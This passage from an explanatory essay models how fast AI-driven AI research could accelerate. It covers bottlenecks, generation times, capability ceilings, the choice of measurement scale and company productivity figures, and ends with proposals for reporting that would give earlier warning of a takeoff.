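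Chollet's point about bottlenecks also applies within the software. Suppose a training method has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other stage costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of AI development than with others, which could cause a spurt of growth that ends when the parts it helps less become the bottleneck.

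Better software may also need more hardware to be useful. In an extreme model they describe, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is the computing power for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In that case, the limited separability claim would hold until A reached T and then fail.

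### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord calls the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once the "generation time". It may be decades for a new way of printing chips, months for a better training run, and seconds for a change to a harness.

Growth in discrete steps behaves very differently from continuous growth. If r is 2 and A and k both start at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If the same gains arrive only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four years. A grows extremely fast but stays finite however long this continues. Ord proves that A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time.

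He thinks it very unlikely that developers could reduce the generation time towards zero. A harness can change in seconds, but if a fixed model keeps redesigning its own harness, the gains will probably run out soon. Training a new model would bring larger gains but take longer.

A minimum generation time might not prevent a fast takeoff, though. Suppose each round doubles A, the first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round takes one month, the minimum. After almost four years, A would be 32 times its starting value. Over the next year, it would double twelve more times, growing another 4,096-fold. The one-month minimum removes the infinity from the model but makes hardly any practical difference, whereas a six-month minimum would make a large one.

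### Ceilings and early saturation

Growth also has to stop somewhere. Ord models a ceiling by subtracting a term that is negligible at first but eventually cancels the growth. Exponential growth then becomes dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. If K is 10, k is 1 per year and A starts at 1, A reaches about 4.5 after two years and 9.4 after five. Without the ceiling, it would reach about 7.4 and 148.

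Several things may limit how far an intelligence explosion can go. Even perfect reasoning cannot replace an experiment or predict a chaotic system. The best possible silicon chips and neural networks may fall far short of what some other technology could achieve. The available training data may lack the information that certain skills require. Progress may also stall much earlier because of some limitation in the AI that started the process, or because the systems become too complex to improve further. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen and still end well short of the greatest possible intelligence, at a level that depends on where it began.

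For a takeoff, the height of the ceiling matters more than its existence. If K were a million, A would be almost the same after two years as without any ceiling. But K is very hard to estimate from early growth. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that fitted the past growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population is about eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

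Measurements of r have the same weakness, since r may change as A rises. Ord concludes that evidence from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, although he accepts that a measured r above 1 would be some evidence for one. This supports Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example, but it equally limits what a sceptic can conclude from r being below 1 today.

### If nothing measures A

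The equation needs a scale for A on which doubling has a meaning, not one that only ranks machines. Suppose A rises from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000 in successive years. Its base-10 logarithm rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. The same machines show exponential growth on the first scale (r = 1) and linear growth on the second (r = 0). Without a reason to prefer one scale, there is no fact about which value of r is correct.

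Growth to infinity depends less on the choice of scale, because when a number grows without bound, so does its logarithm. But some changes of scale can turn a finite limit into an infinite one. A system that succeeds at 99% of its tasks fails once in 100 attempts on average, and one that succeeds at 99.9% fails once in 1,000. At 100%, the number of attempts between failures is infinite, even though the system may have become only slightly better at tasks that were never very hard.

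One solution is to measure efficiency. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms made training a model to the level of GPT-2 about 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026. That scale has a natural zero, and doubling has a clear meaning on it. But it only measures the cost of a fixed result, so it would not show whether an AI system could do something new.

If no good scale exists, forecasters cannot use the equation to predict when an explosion would happen, but they can still ask how much time AI saves. Suppose AI systems help researchers make ten years' worth of advances in one. Progress is then ten times as fast on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. Ord warns that this could be dangerous even if the growth curve keeps its shape, because everyone else would have a tenth of the time to react. The speedup is hard to measure, however, because nobody can observe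 how fast research would have gone without AI.

### Why enhancing people would be slower

In principle, repeated genetic enhancement of humans could form a similar loop. Geneticists could produce people who are better at genetics, who could then find better enhancements for the next generation. This loop would have some advantages over the AI one, because the human brain is already generally intelligent and its abilities are strongly correlated.

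However, the generation time would be about 25 years, since an enhanced child has to grow up and learn genetics before improving the method. Biologists may find ways to run several rounds of selection on cells in a laboratory, but the scientists who design the next improvement would still have to grow up first. And because an organism's program is built into its tissue, the geneticists could not simply install the improvement in themselves.

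We estimated earlier that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11 IQ points, given a perfect genetic predictor and favourable assumptions. If that gain could be repeated every 25 years, it would come to about 4.4 points a decade. Average scores have already risen by about 3 points a decade without genetic enhancement, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Chalmers calculates that three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points, which he thinks could take people beyond the present human range, but nowhere near as far beyond it as humans are beyond mice.

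In the 25 years it would take the first enhanced children to grow up, AI developers could complete 100 three-month rounds of improvement. If each round made their systems only 1% more capable, the systems would end up 2.7 times as capable. Hutter also thinks that physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity through drugs or genetic engineering. Large enhancements of human intelligence may still be possible, but they could not produce a takeoff within months.

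### From improving AI to everything else

Even with a feedback loop in AI research, many other abilities could improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities. They expect faster progress where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, than where results come slowly or are hard to judge.

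A weak form of the single-quantity claim matters here. If abilities are strongly correlated because they share a cause, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, better AI researchers will probably lead to systems that are better at most things. In the "contingent" world, developers would have to improve each ability separately, and some of the necessary data would arrive only as fast as patients recover or customers make decisions. Even then, a narrow system might discover a much better general method of learning, which would spread the gains to other abilities.

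### Measurements of AI-driven AI research

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would speed up without any increase in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

From existing data, they estimate that raising a model's ECI by one point takes about a 15% increase in efficiency. They also estimate that, over time, 15% more research effort leads to about 15% more efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself if each one-point gain lets a company do at least 15% more research, since that would be enough to produce the next one-point gain.

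The actual figure has probably been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, one point leads to roughly 0.56 of a further point, then 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. The feedback would amplify progress from other sources but could not keep accelerating by itself.

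The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, though they believed they had worked faster. METR later surveyed technical workers, who put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Research as a whole also gains less than the tasks people do, because it needs computers as well as people.

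The 15% threshold is uncertain. It is based on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the factor is ten, as Anson Ho more recently guessed, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. If the factor is two, the bottom of his range, the threshold rises to about 24%. Research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold.

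The gain per point may also have risen recently, even if it averages 9%. Suppose the total gain was twofold after the first 12 points and reached fourfold after the last four. Each of the first 12 points would have added about 6%, and each of the last four about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each additional point is increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

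Other company figures are also rising. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures are all self-reported, and lines of code and computing use do not measure how much better the resulting AI is.

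AI could also take over much of the research well before it doubled the pace of progress. If an AI system did a quarter of a company's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would take 75% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.33 times. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to do half the research instantly. The speed-up could be larger if AI also helped people with the rest.

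Better data would narrow the range of answers considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Ord proposes that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, because a fall from months to weeks would be a warning sign that benchmark scores don't show.
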